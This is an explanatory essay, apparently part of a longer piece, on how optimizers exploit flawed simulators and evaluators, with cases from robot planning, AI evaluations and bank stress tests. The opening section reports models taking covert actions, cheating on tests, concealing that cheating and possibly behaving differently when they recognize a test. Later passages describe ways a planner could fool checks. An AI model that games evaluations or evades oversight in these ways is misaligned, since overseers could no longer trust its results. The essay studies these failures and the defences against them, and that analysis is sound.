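In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information that a user needs, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

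But the model's written reasoning often referred to being tested, and did so more often as training went on. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that unawareness made them more common, so they couldn't rule out that recognizing tests accounted for part of the improvement. If it did, the rate in ordinary use would be higher than 0.4%, though the tests can't show how much higher.

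A model that recognizes a test may still behave badly in front of the evaluators. In an evaluation published on 26 June, METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the model cheated openly in the tests. This doesn't show that recognition had no effect, because METR didn't report how the same model behaves when it takes a task to be real. Recognition could even make a model behave worse in tests than in use, if the model treats a test as a puzzle in which cheating harms nobody.

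### When the result depends on how cheating counts

METR's main measure is the "50% time horizon", the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts:

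| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for finding faults in the test. Leaving them out leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

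METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model was not far beyond the state of the art partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. New tasks with the same kinds of fault would help no more than fresh scenarios did against the outlet plan.

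METR found the open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported cheating and attempts to conceal it. This suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more if a future model showed far less of this behaviour, because training might have taught the model to evade detection rather than to behave better. METR says evaluators can't determine which has happened from an ordinary evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

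## What limits the damage when the simulator is wrong

The water agency will never have a perfect simulator, but it can limit the damage from its errors. It can score plans pessimistically, compare several models, search less intensively, or try plans outside the simulator.

Two earlier plans are useful test cases. The outlet plan scores 95% because the simulator lets water out from below the dam's lowest opening, but on the real river the plan holds supply 40% of the time. The irrigation district's plan scores 78% because simulated rivers never have missing readings, but its real value is about 51%.

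### Scoring a plan by its worst nearby distribution

In *distributionally robust optimization*, the agency treats the generator's probabilities as only roughly right. It defines an "ambiguity set" of distributions close to the generator's, and gives each plan

robust score = lowest mean of f under R, over all distributions R in the set

where f is again the simulator's verdict on the plan. The agency then picks the plan with the highest robust score.

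A plan's robust score is its lowest mean over a set of distributions. If the set includes the real distribution of droughts, P, the score can't be higher than the plan's mean under P. This holds for every plan, whoever wrote it and however long they searched, so a planner can push the score above that mean only by exploiting something the set leaves out.

The distributions the set leaves out depend on how the agency measures closeness. Suppose the set includes every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1. The worst of these for a given plan moves 10% of the probability from scenarios where the plan passes to scenarios where it fails, so every pass-or-fail plan that can fail loses the same 10 points. The outlet plan drops from 95% to 85% and an honest plan from 80% to 70%. The forecasts are more cautious, but the agency still chooses the outlet plan. To include the real river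 with its missing readings, the distance would have to be at least 0.97, and every plan that can fail would then score close to zero.

Other sets use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. In its usual form, such a set contains only distributions that reweight scenarios the generator can already draw. The generator never draws a missing reading, so no set of this kind contains the real river's distribution, however large the agency makes it.

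The *Wasserstein distance* lets the scenarios themselves change. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a plan's result changes by at most L for each unit of change in the scenario. Pairing each generated scenario with the one it turns into gives, for a set of radius ε,

mean of f under Q − mean of f under R ≤ L × average distance moved ≤ L × ε

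Sensitive plans can now lose more than steady ones, so the ranking can change. According to *Scenario-based Regularization* (Fonseca and Junca, 2025), when the radius ε is small, the worst average cost is roughly the ordinary average plus ε times a measure of how steeply the cost changes around the sampled scenarios. This measure is close to the steepest slope under one version of the distance and is the average slope under another.

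If every scenario's first-season rainfall shifts by a millionth of an inch, no row of a lookup plan's table matches, and the plan's score falls from 100% to about 70%. The planner can make the table accept near matches, but then some new scenarios will match the wrong row.

Whether it also works on the district's plan depends on how the agency measures distance. If a missing reading counts as one unit, a set of radius 1 includes a river with one gap in the first year of every future, and the plan's robust score is at most 50%. If the agency measures only volumes of water, the gaps don't affect the score, so the agency has to think of missing readings before the planner does.

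Fonseca and Junca warn that the right version of the distance and the right radius are rarely obvious in advance. In their example, two versions gave similar average losses on new data, but one consistently had larger extreme losses. For some problems the method reduces to ordinary averaging and adds no robustness. Fonseca and Junca propose penalizing steep slopes at scenarios the analyst picks, such as past crises, and report that this improved the worst outcomes in a portfolio problem. This is weaker against a planner who knows the chosen scenarios, because the planner can make the plan insensitive at exactly those points.

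None of these sets helps with the outlet plan, because they change how often droughts occur or what the droughts look like but leave the faulty line of code the same. The outlet plan does well in almost every simulated drought, so it does well under almost any mix of them.

The agency could also be pessimistic about the simulator's own predictions, for example by allowing for a 1% error in every step. By the limit derived earlier, a plan with an effective horizon of 34 steps could then lose up to 8.4 of a possible 34 units of reward. This penalty would also apply to plans that don't exploit the simulator, and a 1% allowance isn't enough, because the simulator is wrong every time it simulates a release of water from below the outlet.

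### Reactive plans outside the modelled set

A related method, robust optimization, uses a set of outcomes instead of a set of distributions. A plan has to work for every outcome in the set. Zhu and Bertsimas (2025), in *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization*, show that plans that react can do better than fixed plans inside such a set but can fail badly outside it.

Their example is a power producer who expects 2 units of renewable supply in each of two periods. The producer earns 1 for each unit it allocates to either of two uses and pays 100 for each unit it imports to cover a shortfall. Supply in either period can differ from the forecast by up to 1 unit, but the two differences can total at most 1 unit.

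- The best fixed plan allocates 1 unit in each period, and earns 2.
- The best reactive plan gives 1 unit to the first use and 1 + u to the second, where u is the difference from the forecast. It earns at least 3.

If supply falls 1.5 units short, the reactive plan gives the second use −0.5 units, which is physically impossible. The fixed plan would need expensive imports, but the producer could still carry it out.

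Zhu and Bertsimas recommend larger sets for requirements that must never fail. If the rule has to avoid negative allocations for shortfalls of up to 2 units, the best plan gives each use 1 + u/2. Supply can't fall by more than 2, so this plan never allocates a negative amount, and it still earns at least 3. In general, stronger guarantees force the plan to react less, until in the limit it is fixed. Zhu and Bertsimas also advise testing plans on outcomes beyond the modelled set.

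Their paper is a short note built around this example, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often. The failure in the example was also unintended. A planner who knows the limits of the scenario set can deliberately write cautious rules for conditions inside it and generous ones for conditions outside. That plan would get the same robust score as one that is cautious everywhere.

### Training on many slightly different simulators

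Every simulator contains numbers that nobody knows exactly, such as an evaporation rate or the friction between a ball and a plate. In a method called *domain randomization*, roboticists often draw these numbers at random to produce many slightly different simulators, then train a policy (a plan that reacts) on all of them. A policy that depends on one exact friction value will do badly in most of the simulators.

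Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, added a way to decide when a policy has trained on enough simulators. Their algorithm, SPOTA, estimates the "simulation optimization bias" of a candidate policy c:

G(c) = highest mean return of any policy − mean return of c

Both means are over all the simulators that the random draws could produce. SPOTA can only run a sample of them, so it uses

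estimate of G(c) = highest sample average of any policy − sample average of c

As shown earlier for optimizing over a sample, the highest sample average is on average at least as high as the highest true mean. The estimate therefore tends to be too large, which is the safe direction for a stopping rule. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
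2. Draw several new sets. On each, continue training from the candidate to get a "reference" policy.
3. Run the candidate and each reference on that reference's own simulators, with the same random starting conditions, and record how much better the reference does. Replace negative differences with zero.
4. Average the differences and use the bootstrap to get an upper bound: twice the average minus a low percentile of the bootstrap averages.
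5. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise increase the number of simulators, for example by doubling it, and start again.

Suppose the references beat the candidate by 4 points on average, and 5% of the bootstrap averages are below 3. The bound is then 2 × 4 − 3 = 5 points. With approximately 95% confidence, the candidate's average return over simulators from the same distribution is at most 5 points below the best possible. The confidence is approximate partly because training may not find the best policy for a reference's simulators, which makes the estimated gap too low. The references also take a lot of computing. With ten of them, each trained on as many simulators as the candidate, only one simulator in eleven goes into training the policy the robot will use.

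Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on a simulated robot arm that balances a ball on a plate. Returns above 350 meant excellent performance, and those below 100 meant complete failure. The policy they examined in detail had an upper bound of 55. It coped with every ball mass they tried and with large shifts in the ball's centre of mass. It failed when friction was too high to get the ball rolling, or when the plate was slippery and the controls had a long delay. A policy trained on a single simulator maintained its performance over a narrower range of conditions.

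The bound measures overfitting to the sampled simulators but misses any error they all share. Suppose the agency randomizes evaporation, demand and leakage, but every version of the simulator leaves out the outlet. The candidate is the outlet plan, which scores 95% in every version. The references are optimized starting from the outlet plan and score little better, so the differences are close to zero and SPOTA stops with a tight bound. On the real river, the plan is about 40 points worse than the best honest plan.

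More simulators wouldn't help, because G compares the candidate with the policy that does best in simulation, and the shared error inflates both scores. The agency could also randomize the outlet's height, but if it had thought of this, it would have put the outlet in the simulator from the start.

### Penalizing disagreement between models

Instead of training on many models, the agency can score each plan in several and subtract a penalty when they disagree:

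penalized score = average score − λ × standard deviation of the scores

Suppose five teams write simulators and only one team includes the outlet. The outlet plan scores 95% in four of them and 40% in the fifth, for an average of 84% and a standard deviation of 22 points. A plan that doesn't exploit the missing outlet and scores 80% in all five beats it for any λ above about 0.2. One correct simulator can therefore be enough to reject the outlet plan, even when that plan scores higher in the other four.

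But if all five teams forget the outlet, the plan scores 95% everywhere and the penalty is zero. The penalty responds only to the part of the error that differs between models. As with correlated plans earlier, if the errors have standard deviation σ and the correlation between any two models is r, that part has a standard deviation of

σ × √(1 − r)

At a correlation of 0.9, this is only about a third of the typical error. Averaging the models doesn't remove the shared part either. With m models, the error of the average has a standard deviation of

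σ × √(r + (1 − r)/m)

which never falls below σ × √r. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand models remove less than 30% of the error.

A search that maximizes the penalized score also tends to make the problem worse. It moves away from plans whose errors differ between models, so the remaining errors are mostly shared. A planner who knows the river can directly target a mistake that every team is likely to make.

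Tian and colleagues tried this kind of penalty on the Wall task by retraining DINO-WM's predictor four times and penalizing disagreement among the four copies and the original. The final plans' success rate rose from 39% to 61%, compared with 82% when using corrected data. The copies presumably learned from the same faulty positions as the original, which would explain why the penalty only partly solved the problem.

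### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues' own remedy, the *round-trip check*, uses a single world model. The model predicts the states that a plan's actions would lead to. A small network then takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates which action would move the robot from the first to the second. If the estimate doesn't match the planned action, the prediction may be wrong.

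The network learns from recorded transitions in the world model's training data. The models in the study predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same state. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five. The planner then minimizes

predicted cost + β × (spread of predicted costs / spread of mismatches) × mismatch

where the mismatch is the average squared difference between the planned and estimated sums. The spreads are standard deviations over the current candidates, and they put the two terms on the same scale.

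On Wall, for example, the model predicts only half the real movement. If the planned actions add up to 4, the predicted movement is what 2 units of action would really produce, so the network estimates 2 and the plan receives a penalty. This works even if nobody knows the data is faulty.

The check raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 76%, and added at most 3.1% to the planning time on any task. It helped most where long searches had lost many good plans:

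| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost without the check | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

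The gain was small on Reacher, where the planner controls torques and the effects of actions aren't additive. For planners whose search had lost few solved problems, the check brought no significant gain and may have done harm. Tian and colleagues recommend not adding it to those planners.

The planner in these tests optimizes against the check to some extent, because the mismatch is part of the objective it minimizes. When the search on Wall ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, a drop of about 16 of the 148 problems. This may mean that a longer search starts to find plans that score well on both the model and the check but fail when carried out. But success on Cube rose slightly with the longer search, and tripling the number of candidates per iteration didn't reduce success on Wall. Even after 60 iterations on Wall, the planner did far better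 with the check than without it (65% against 28%).

Tian and colleagues do not report testing the check against attacks designed to fool it. This matters because, as they mention, researchers have evaded many detectors of manipulated images by designing attacks against them.

A similar check would pass the outlet plan, because it detects only predictions that don't fit the planned actions. If the plan releases 100 units of water from below the outlet, the simulator lowers storage by 100 units. Working backwards from that drop gives a release of 100 units, so the mismatch is zero.

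How the agency uses such a check also affects how long it remains useful. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers "helper" models that developers use to supervise a main AI system. It argues that the main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it trains directly on the helper's output than if its training has little to do with that output. More ability and computing power also make exploitation more likely. By this reasoning, the agency could leave the check out of the search and apply it once to the finished plan. But the check would then no longer steer the search, and that steering produced the gain on Wall. If the agency sends failed plans back for another attempt, the planner is again learning from the check.

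### Choosing at random from the good plans

Another approach is to search less hard. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a method called a *quantilizer*. The agency collects proposals from a source it trusts, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the plan with the highest score.

Let B be any group of bad plans, and b the chance that a random proposal belongs to it. Bad plans make up at most b of all proposals, and the top group makes up q of them. So even if every bad plan is in the top group,

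chance of picking a bad plan ≤ b/q

If 1 in 10,000 proposals exploits a flaw in the simulator, a proposal picked at random from the top 1% has at most a 1% chance (0.0001/0.01) of being one that does. This limit holds even if the agency doesn't know what the flaw is or how much it inflates the score.

The same reasoning gives a limit on the average damage. If a random proposal would cause C dollars of damage on average, the chosen plan causes at most C/q on average. With q at 1%, average damage of $1 million can become as much as $100 million.

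The agency gives up some quality in return. For the earlier random proposals, of which 1 in 10,000 uses the outlet flaw, the results would be:

| Pick at random from | Chance of an outlet plan | Expected real pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The top 10% | 0.1% | 75.2% |
| The top 1% | 1% | 77.6% |
| The top 0.1% | 10% | 76.2% |
| The top 0.01% | 100% | 40% |

A small q improves the choice among honest plans but raises the chance of picking a flawed plan. The best q depends on how common flawed plans are, which the agency can't easily measure because it would have to recognize flaws it doesn't know about.

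The bound also weakens with repeated use. If the agency chooses a new plan every year for 34 years, with a 1% chance each time of picking a flawed one, the chance of picking at least one flawed plan is 29%. Selecting again from the winners weakens it more, because taking the top tenth of each round's winners for four rounds is the same as taking the top 0.01% at once. The cross-entropy method does something similar over its iterations.

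The bound fails if the planner controls the proposals. A planner who suspects that the simulator handles low storage badly might use the outlet flaw in 1 of every 50 proposals. With q at 1%, the formula then gives a meaningless limit of 200%, and the outlet plans would fill the entire top 1%. A planner can get the same result by submitting many slightly different copies of one flawed plan.

So the proposals have to come from people or programs that nobody has selected for high scores, such as engineers who write operating rules in the ordinary way. This protects the agency as long as such engineers rarely exploit a flaw by accident. But it also rules out most of what a very capable planner could contribute, because the agency would be choosing among plans that ordinary engineers might have written.

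### Trials outside the simulator

Real-world trials encounter scenarios in their real proportions and show the plan's real consequences. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gives the same margin of error as for fresh hidden scenarios, but around the plan's real value rather than its simulated value.

A few trials are enough to expose a large error. With ten independent trials, the margin at 95% confidence is 39 points, and the outlet plan's score is 55 points too high. The outlet plan would pass eight or more of the ten trials only about 1% of the time, while a plan with a real pass rate of 78% would do so about 62% of the time. Ten trials are too few to distinguish a plan that passes 78% of the time from one that passes 75%.

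A robotics laboratory can run ten trials in an afternoon, but one full trial of a reservoir plan takes decades. The agency can still test parts of the plan. It could list the conditions that the winning plan relies on but the operating records don't cover, and check those first. For the outlet plan, very low storage would be at the top of the list, and the dam's drawings would show whether the simulator is right about it.

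Trials can also show how long to search. Tian and colleagues suggest first running their iteration-by-iteration test on about 50 separate problems to see whether a planner needs a remedy. They also used separate problems to choose when to stop searching. This restored the final plans to their peak success rate on Wall, but helped little on Cube and not at all on TwoRoom.

If real trials cost too much, the agency can test the plan in a second simulator that other people built. A plan that exploits a mistake in the first will usually lose its advantage in the second, unless both contain the same mistake. Muratore and colleagues trained policies in each of two physics engines, Vortex and Bullet, and tested them in both. The policies did worse in the engine they hadn't trained in, even though the researchers had made the two as similar as possible. Randomized training made the drop smaller. A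 classical controller, whose settings come from equations instead of training runs, did well in both.

Muratore and colleagues point out that SPOTA's guarantee doesn't apply to this test, because the two engines handle some settings, such as friction, differently. They left trials on a real robot for later work, so the experiment shows only that randomization helps a policy transfer between simulators.

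A second simulator is useful only while the planner can't optimize against it. If the agency reports scores from both, a search will select plans that do well in both, and the two act like one larger simulator. The builders may also share data, textbooks and habits. Two river models written by separate teams would probably both supply a complete set of gauge readings, so the district's plan would score 78% in each.

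Real trials have a similar weakness if the plan can recognize them, as Volkswagen's software recognized the laboratory test.

### Should anyone build a planner that maximizes the score?

All the remedies so far leave the planner's aim unchanged. In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against building AI systems that aim to find the plan with the highest evaluation. In the designs he criticized, an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" evaluates them. The grader might be a person, a program, or a prediction of what a wise person would conclude.

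Turner's argument goes roughly like this:

- An actor that wants the highest grade will submit any plan that gets one, including a plan that fools the grader.
- The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so if the system can do many different things, some plans will fool the grader badly.
- A more capable actor gets better at finding such plans, and knowing how the grader works makes this easier.

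He was about 95% confident that developers won't train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar ability, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the planner. He didn't think a Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse would fix the design, because a wide search would also find the flaws in the prior.

Turner illustrated the alternative with two children. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and the other wants to work hard. They behave alike at first, but as they get smarter, the first starts to notice what sways his mother's judgment, while the second has no reason to look for this. Turner objects to the first child's aim, not to using grades in training or to a planner that compares a few plans and picks the one that seems best.

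Suppose two AI planners in the water example both know about the outlet. One aims for a high score and submits the outlet plan, while the other aims to get people water and reports the fault instead, giving up the high score. A blind search with no information about dams would submit the outlet plan under either aim, because it selects plans only by score. Turner's distinction therefore matters most for planners that know more than the people who built the simulator, which are the planners the other remedies handle worst.

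Critics replied that this moves the problem instead of solving it, because the process of giving an AI system the right values can go wrong too. A child who was meant to value hard work might come to value difficulty for its own sake, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. A system that pursues slightly wrong values with great skill may do as much harm as one that fools a grader. Its designers would call its plan an exploit, even though the plan is a clever way to satisfy the values the system was given.

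Turner answered that values, unlike a grader, don't have to be perfect. A person can care about someone without defining caring exactly, and doesn't look for situations that would trick that feeling. A system that cares about the outcome has a reason to avoid plans that would fool its own judgment, whereas one that cares about the grade has a reason to seek them out. His critics weren't convinced, because a system with the wrong values would protect them just as carefully.

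They also disagreed about how secure a grader needs to be. One reply was that it only has to withstand the plans that the particular actor can find, not every possible plan. Another was that charitable funders already judge proposals from people who want their money, and they improve their checks rather than give up on evaluation. Turner accepted that funders have to protect themselves against other people, but he thought it unwise for designers to build the opponent themselves.

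Another objection was that a system searching every plan for the highest score might outcompete one that doesn't. Turner expected the opposite, since such a search wastes effort on plans that only look good and on defending the grader against them. People usually consider just a few plans at a time. Critics pointed out that whatever process produces those few plans has already done much of the selecting. People also talk themselves into cults and bad ideologies without searching every possible plan.

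Neither side offered experiments. Measurements on robot planners support Turner's premise that a longer search for a high score can turn a good plan into a bad one, but some of the planners lost nothing. His alternative remains harder to test. An agency that builds its own planner would have to find out whether the planner aims for good water management or a high score, and a planner that aims for a high score has good reason to behave well while the agency is checking. An agency that receives plans from an irrigation district can't choose the planner's aims.

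## Should the scenarios be published? The case of bank stress tests

A bank regulator, like an agency that receives plans from an irrigation district, can't choose the aims of those it tests. Large banks save money if the test makes them look safer, and they employ people who understand lending and trading very well. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, proposed publishing the full details of its stress test for large banks. Its Board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026).

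### From a scenario to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and can absorb losses. The test mainly uses the common equity tier 1 ratio, which is the bank's common equity divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less.

Each year the Federal Reserve tests banks' balance sheets against one "severely adverse" scenario, a hypothetical deep recession. According to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), 21 component models use the scenario and each bank's data to project losses, revenue and capital ratios over nine quarters. Banks with large trading businesses also face a "global market shock", a sudden change in many prices and interest rates, applied to the positions they hold on a particular date.

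Since 2020 the result has determined a bank's stress capital buffer:

buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

All the terms are percentages of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer can't be below 2.5%. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Its capital ratio starts at 12% and falls to 9% in the scenario, and it plans dividends of 0.5%, so its buffer is 3.5%. Adding the ordinary minimum of 4.5% gives 8%, so the bank needs $80 billion of capital before any other surcharges. If it reduces the projected fall by 0.4 percentage points, it needs $4 billion less, whether or not it would lose less in a real recession.

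In a stress test, the balance sheet is the plan, the 21 models are the simulator, and the ensemble is a single recession. The Fed wants to know how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, not in an average future, so sampling error is the difference between this recession and others of similar severity that the Fed could have chosen.

### What banks could see before 2025, and what they can see now

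The Fed had already been publishing its approach to designing scenarios since 2013, and since 2019 it had also described the structure of its models and listed their key variables. Barr, a Fed governor who had earlier led its bank supervision, cast the vote against the final rules. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), he adds that the Fed explained material model changes in full and phased them in over two years. But the banks didn't have the full equations, so they couldn't calculate their own results exactly.

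The staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes what the Fed proposed to disclose. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell and Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency* give the deadlines for the models.

| | Before | October 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Final version by 15 February | Draft around 15 October, at least 30 days for comments, final version by 15 February |
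| Models | Structure and key variables | Equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, every year by 15 May |
| Material model changes | Internal review, then a two-year phase-in | Public comment first, with a final decision by 15 May |
| Date of the balance sheet | 31 December | 30 September |

A model change counts as material if it could move any one bank's projected ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or move the banks' ratios by at least 0.1 points on average, ignoring direction.

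With the equations and coefficients, a bank can rebuild much of the simulator and test as many balance sheets as it likes. Previously, it got at most one official result a year. The proposal also makes the scenarios easier to predict. The Fed had already published guides for unemployment and house prices, and it proposed guides for seven more variables, including share prices and commercial property prices.

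The final rules are largely similar to the proposals, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (2026), a Brazilian news report. Each year the Fed must invite comments on the scenarios and on material changes to its models. Banks with large trading books will face two global market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes each bank the larger loss. From 2028 it will average the results from the latest two years for any bank tested in both. The Fed expects the changes together to roughly halve the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements without materially changing their total.

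### What each measure does

Averaging treats noise. Suppose a bank's risk stays the same, but its result varies independently from year to year with standard deviation s. Without averaging, the change from one year to the next has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With averaging, the change in the buffer is

(this year's result + last year's)/2 − (last year's + the result before that)/2

Last year's result cancels, leaving half the difference between two independent results. The standard deviation is √2 × s/2, half what it was without averaging. So averaging could produce the Fed's expected reduction without any change to the models or scenarios. If a bank's risk drifts from year to year, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the changes by less, about 29% when each change is independent of the last. Averaging also delays the response to a real increase in risk.

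Averaging does not remove an error that a bank exploits every year. If exploiting the error reduces the projected fall by 0.4 points in both years, it also reduces the two-year average by 0.4 points.

The second market shock enlarges the set of scenarios. If the two shocks are equally severe on average and produce independent losses with standard deviation s, the larger loss averages 0.56s more than the loss from a single shock. The same effect makes the better of two equally good plans look better than it is, but here it works against the bank. A position that does well in one shock may also do badly in the other.

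But two shocks are still very few compared with the number of ways to take risk. Suppose a trading book is exposed to 100 risk factors, and its loss is the sum of each exposure times the change in that factor. The book will show no loss in either shock if its exposures satisfy just two equations. That leaves 98 independent ways to take risk that neither shock would reveal. Secret shocks would leave just as many, but the bank wouldn't know which risks went undetected.

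The proposal also widened the range of dates on which the Fed can record banks' positions for the market shock. If banks don't know the date in advance, a bank that takes a position only for the test has to hold it longer, which costs more.

Publishing the models gives banks access to the simulator, so they can both report its errors and exploit them. It does not fix noise or a narrow ensemble of scenarios.

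Moving the balance-sheet date from 31 December to 30 September limits one kind of exploitation, although the Fed's stated reason was to allow time for public comment. If the Fed takes balance sheets from 30 September and publishes draft scenarios around 15 October, a bank can't adjust the tested balance sheet to that draft. With a 31 December date, banks would have 11 weeks to do so. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, and other trade groups asked the Fed to keep 31 December, arguing that the change would make projections more volatile and create operational problems.

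The 2026 test had this weakness because the Fed published the draft scenarios in October 2025, before the old date of 31 December. But according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, the Fed kept the existing buffers when it finalized those scenarios. This limited what banks could gain that year. Even with an earlier date, a bank can prepare for features it can predict from the guides.

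### The case for disclosure

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, argues that public input makes the models fairer and more effective and will "improve our accountability to the public", as quoted in regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). A bank that must hold billions of dollars more capital because of a model has a reasonable claim to know how that model works. SIFMA and the other trade groups add a legal argument, that the models and scenarios have the force of law because they impose binding requirements. Bank trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024, partly over this issue.

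Publishing a simulator also lets outsiders find mistakes and omissions. If it is secret, only its owners and a few reviewers can notice them. According to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026), Bowman said that waiting to calculate new buffers would let the Fed use public feedback to correct deficiencies in its models. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports that two new provisions in the final framework came from public comments.

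The third argument is about planning. A bank that doesn't know how the Fed will treat a new line of business may avoid it, or hold extra capital in case the result is bad. Aiken and colleagues say that more predictable requirements would help banks plan and could increase lending to households and businesses. They also expect investors and rating agencies to judge banks' risks better. Averaging provides some of this predictability without disclosing the models, so volatility alone is a weak reason to publish the equations.

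The staff memo acknowledges that disclosure could encourage banks to rely on the same models, and that the comment process could delay improvements while risks build up in areas the test treats lightly.

### Barr's objections

Barr compares full disclosure to handing out the exam questions in advance. He expects banks to find assets whose risk the models underestimate and buy more of them.

For example, two types of loan might each lose 6% in a real recession, while the Fed's models project losses of 4% for the first and 8% for the second. A bank with equal amounts of both has a projected loss of 6%, which is correct. If it moves entirely into the first type, its projected loss falls to 4% while its real loss stays at 6%, even though the bank hasn't hidden or misreported anything. If several banks make the same move, they all become exposed to the same type of loan.

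He also expects comments to bias the models toward understating losses, because banks will object where a model overstates their losses and keep quiet where it understates them. Suppose the errors in projected loss rates follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. If the Fed corrects every overstatement and no understatement, the average error becomes −0.4 points. The test becomes too lenient even though each correction makes the models more accurate. Academics and analysts could report the understatements, but they have less money at stake.

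The first round of comments slightly supports this prediction. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) placed the proposed 2026 scenario at the mild end of the range of past tests. Six trade associations called the proposed scenarios too severe, according to FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. The final scenarios were substantially similar to the draft, but had smaller market shocks for certain securities and commodities, according to a Federal Reserve memo. One reduction doesn't establish a trend, and the change may have been justified.

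Other objections concern the models themselves:

- Public review could make the models slow to change as banks develop new products.
- Banks may invest less in their own risk management and concentrate on the Fed's models. They may also hold less capital above the requirement once the result is easier to predict.
- The proposed changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion.
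- The Fed can't take the details back if disclosure turns out to be a mistake.

The Fed expects changes to its revenue model to offset most of that $115 billion. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the new model would rely on banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, which banks would then have a reason to make more optimistic. He also criticizes the proposal because it acknowledges that gaming will increase but doesn't estimate how much this would lower capital.

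### When secrecy makes things worse

In a theoretical study, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Leitner and Williams show that a secret model discourages gaming but may also discourage useful investments. A regulator can respond by making the secret test easier to pass, but they find that secrecy is still not the best policy if the regulator is uncertain enough about the banks' characteristics. When a failed test harms society, secrecy can also be worse if failing hurts the bank itself either very little or a great deal.

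A made-up example shows why both extremes cause trouble. A bank considers two portfolios. The useful one passes the regulator's model with probability 80%, and the harmful one, which the model sometimes overrates, passes with probability 30%. The bank gains 1 if it holds a portfolio that passes and loses C if the portfolio fails. If the model is secret, the bank holds the useful portfolio when

0.8 × 1 > 0.2 × C

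that is, when C is below 4. By the same calculation, it holds the harmful one when C is below 0.43. If the regulator publishes the model, the bank holds each portfolio exactly when it would pass.

| Cost of failing | Secret model | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.43 | Holds both | Holds the useful one 80% of the time and the harmful one 30% |
| Between 0.43 and 4 | Holds only the useful one | Same |
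| Above 4 | Holds neither | Same |

When the bank's cost of failing is in the middle range, secrecy works very well, because the risk of failing deters the bank only from the harmful portfolio. When the cost is low, secrecy doesn't deter the bank from anything, while disclosure at least stops it from choosing portfolios that would fail. When the cost is high, secrecy deters useful investments too, and disclosure is better if their benefits exceed the damage from the harmful ones.

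The current US test has no single pass mark for the buffer. A worse result raises the requirement gradually, so C is a matter of degree, and nobody has measured it for each bank. The example also gives the bank only two portfolios. A bank that can redesign its portfolio until it passes would hold a harmful one more than 30% of the time under disclosure, which strengthens the case for secrecy when the planner is capable.

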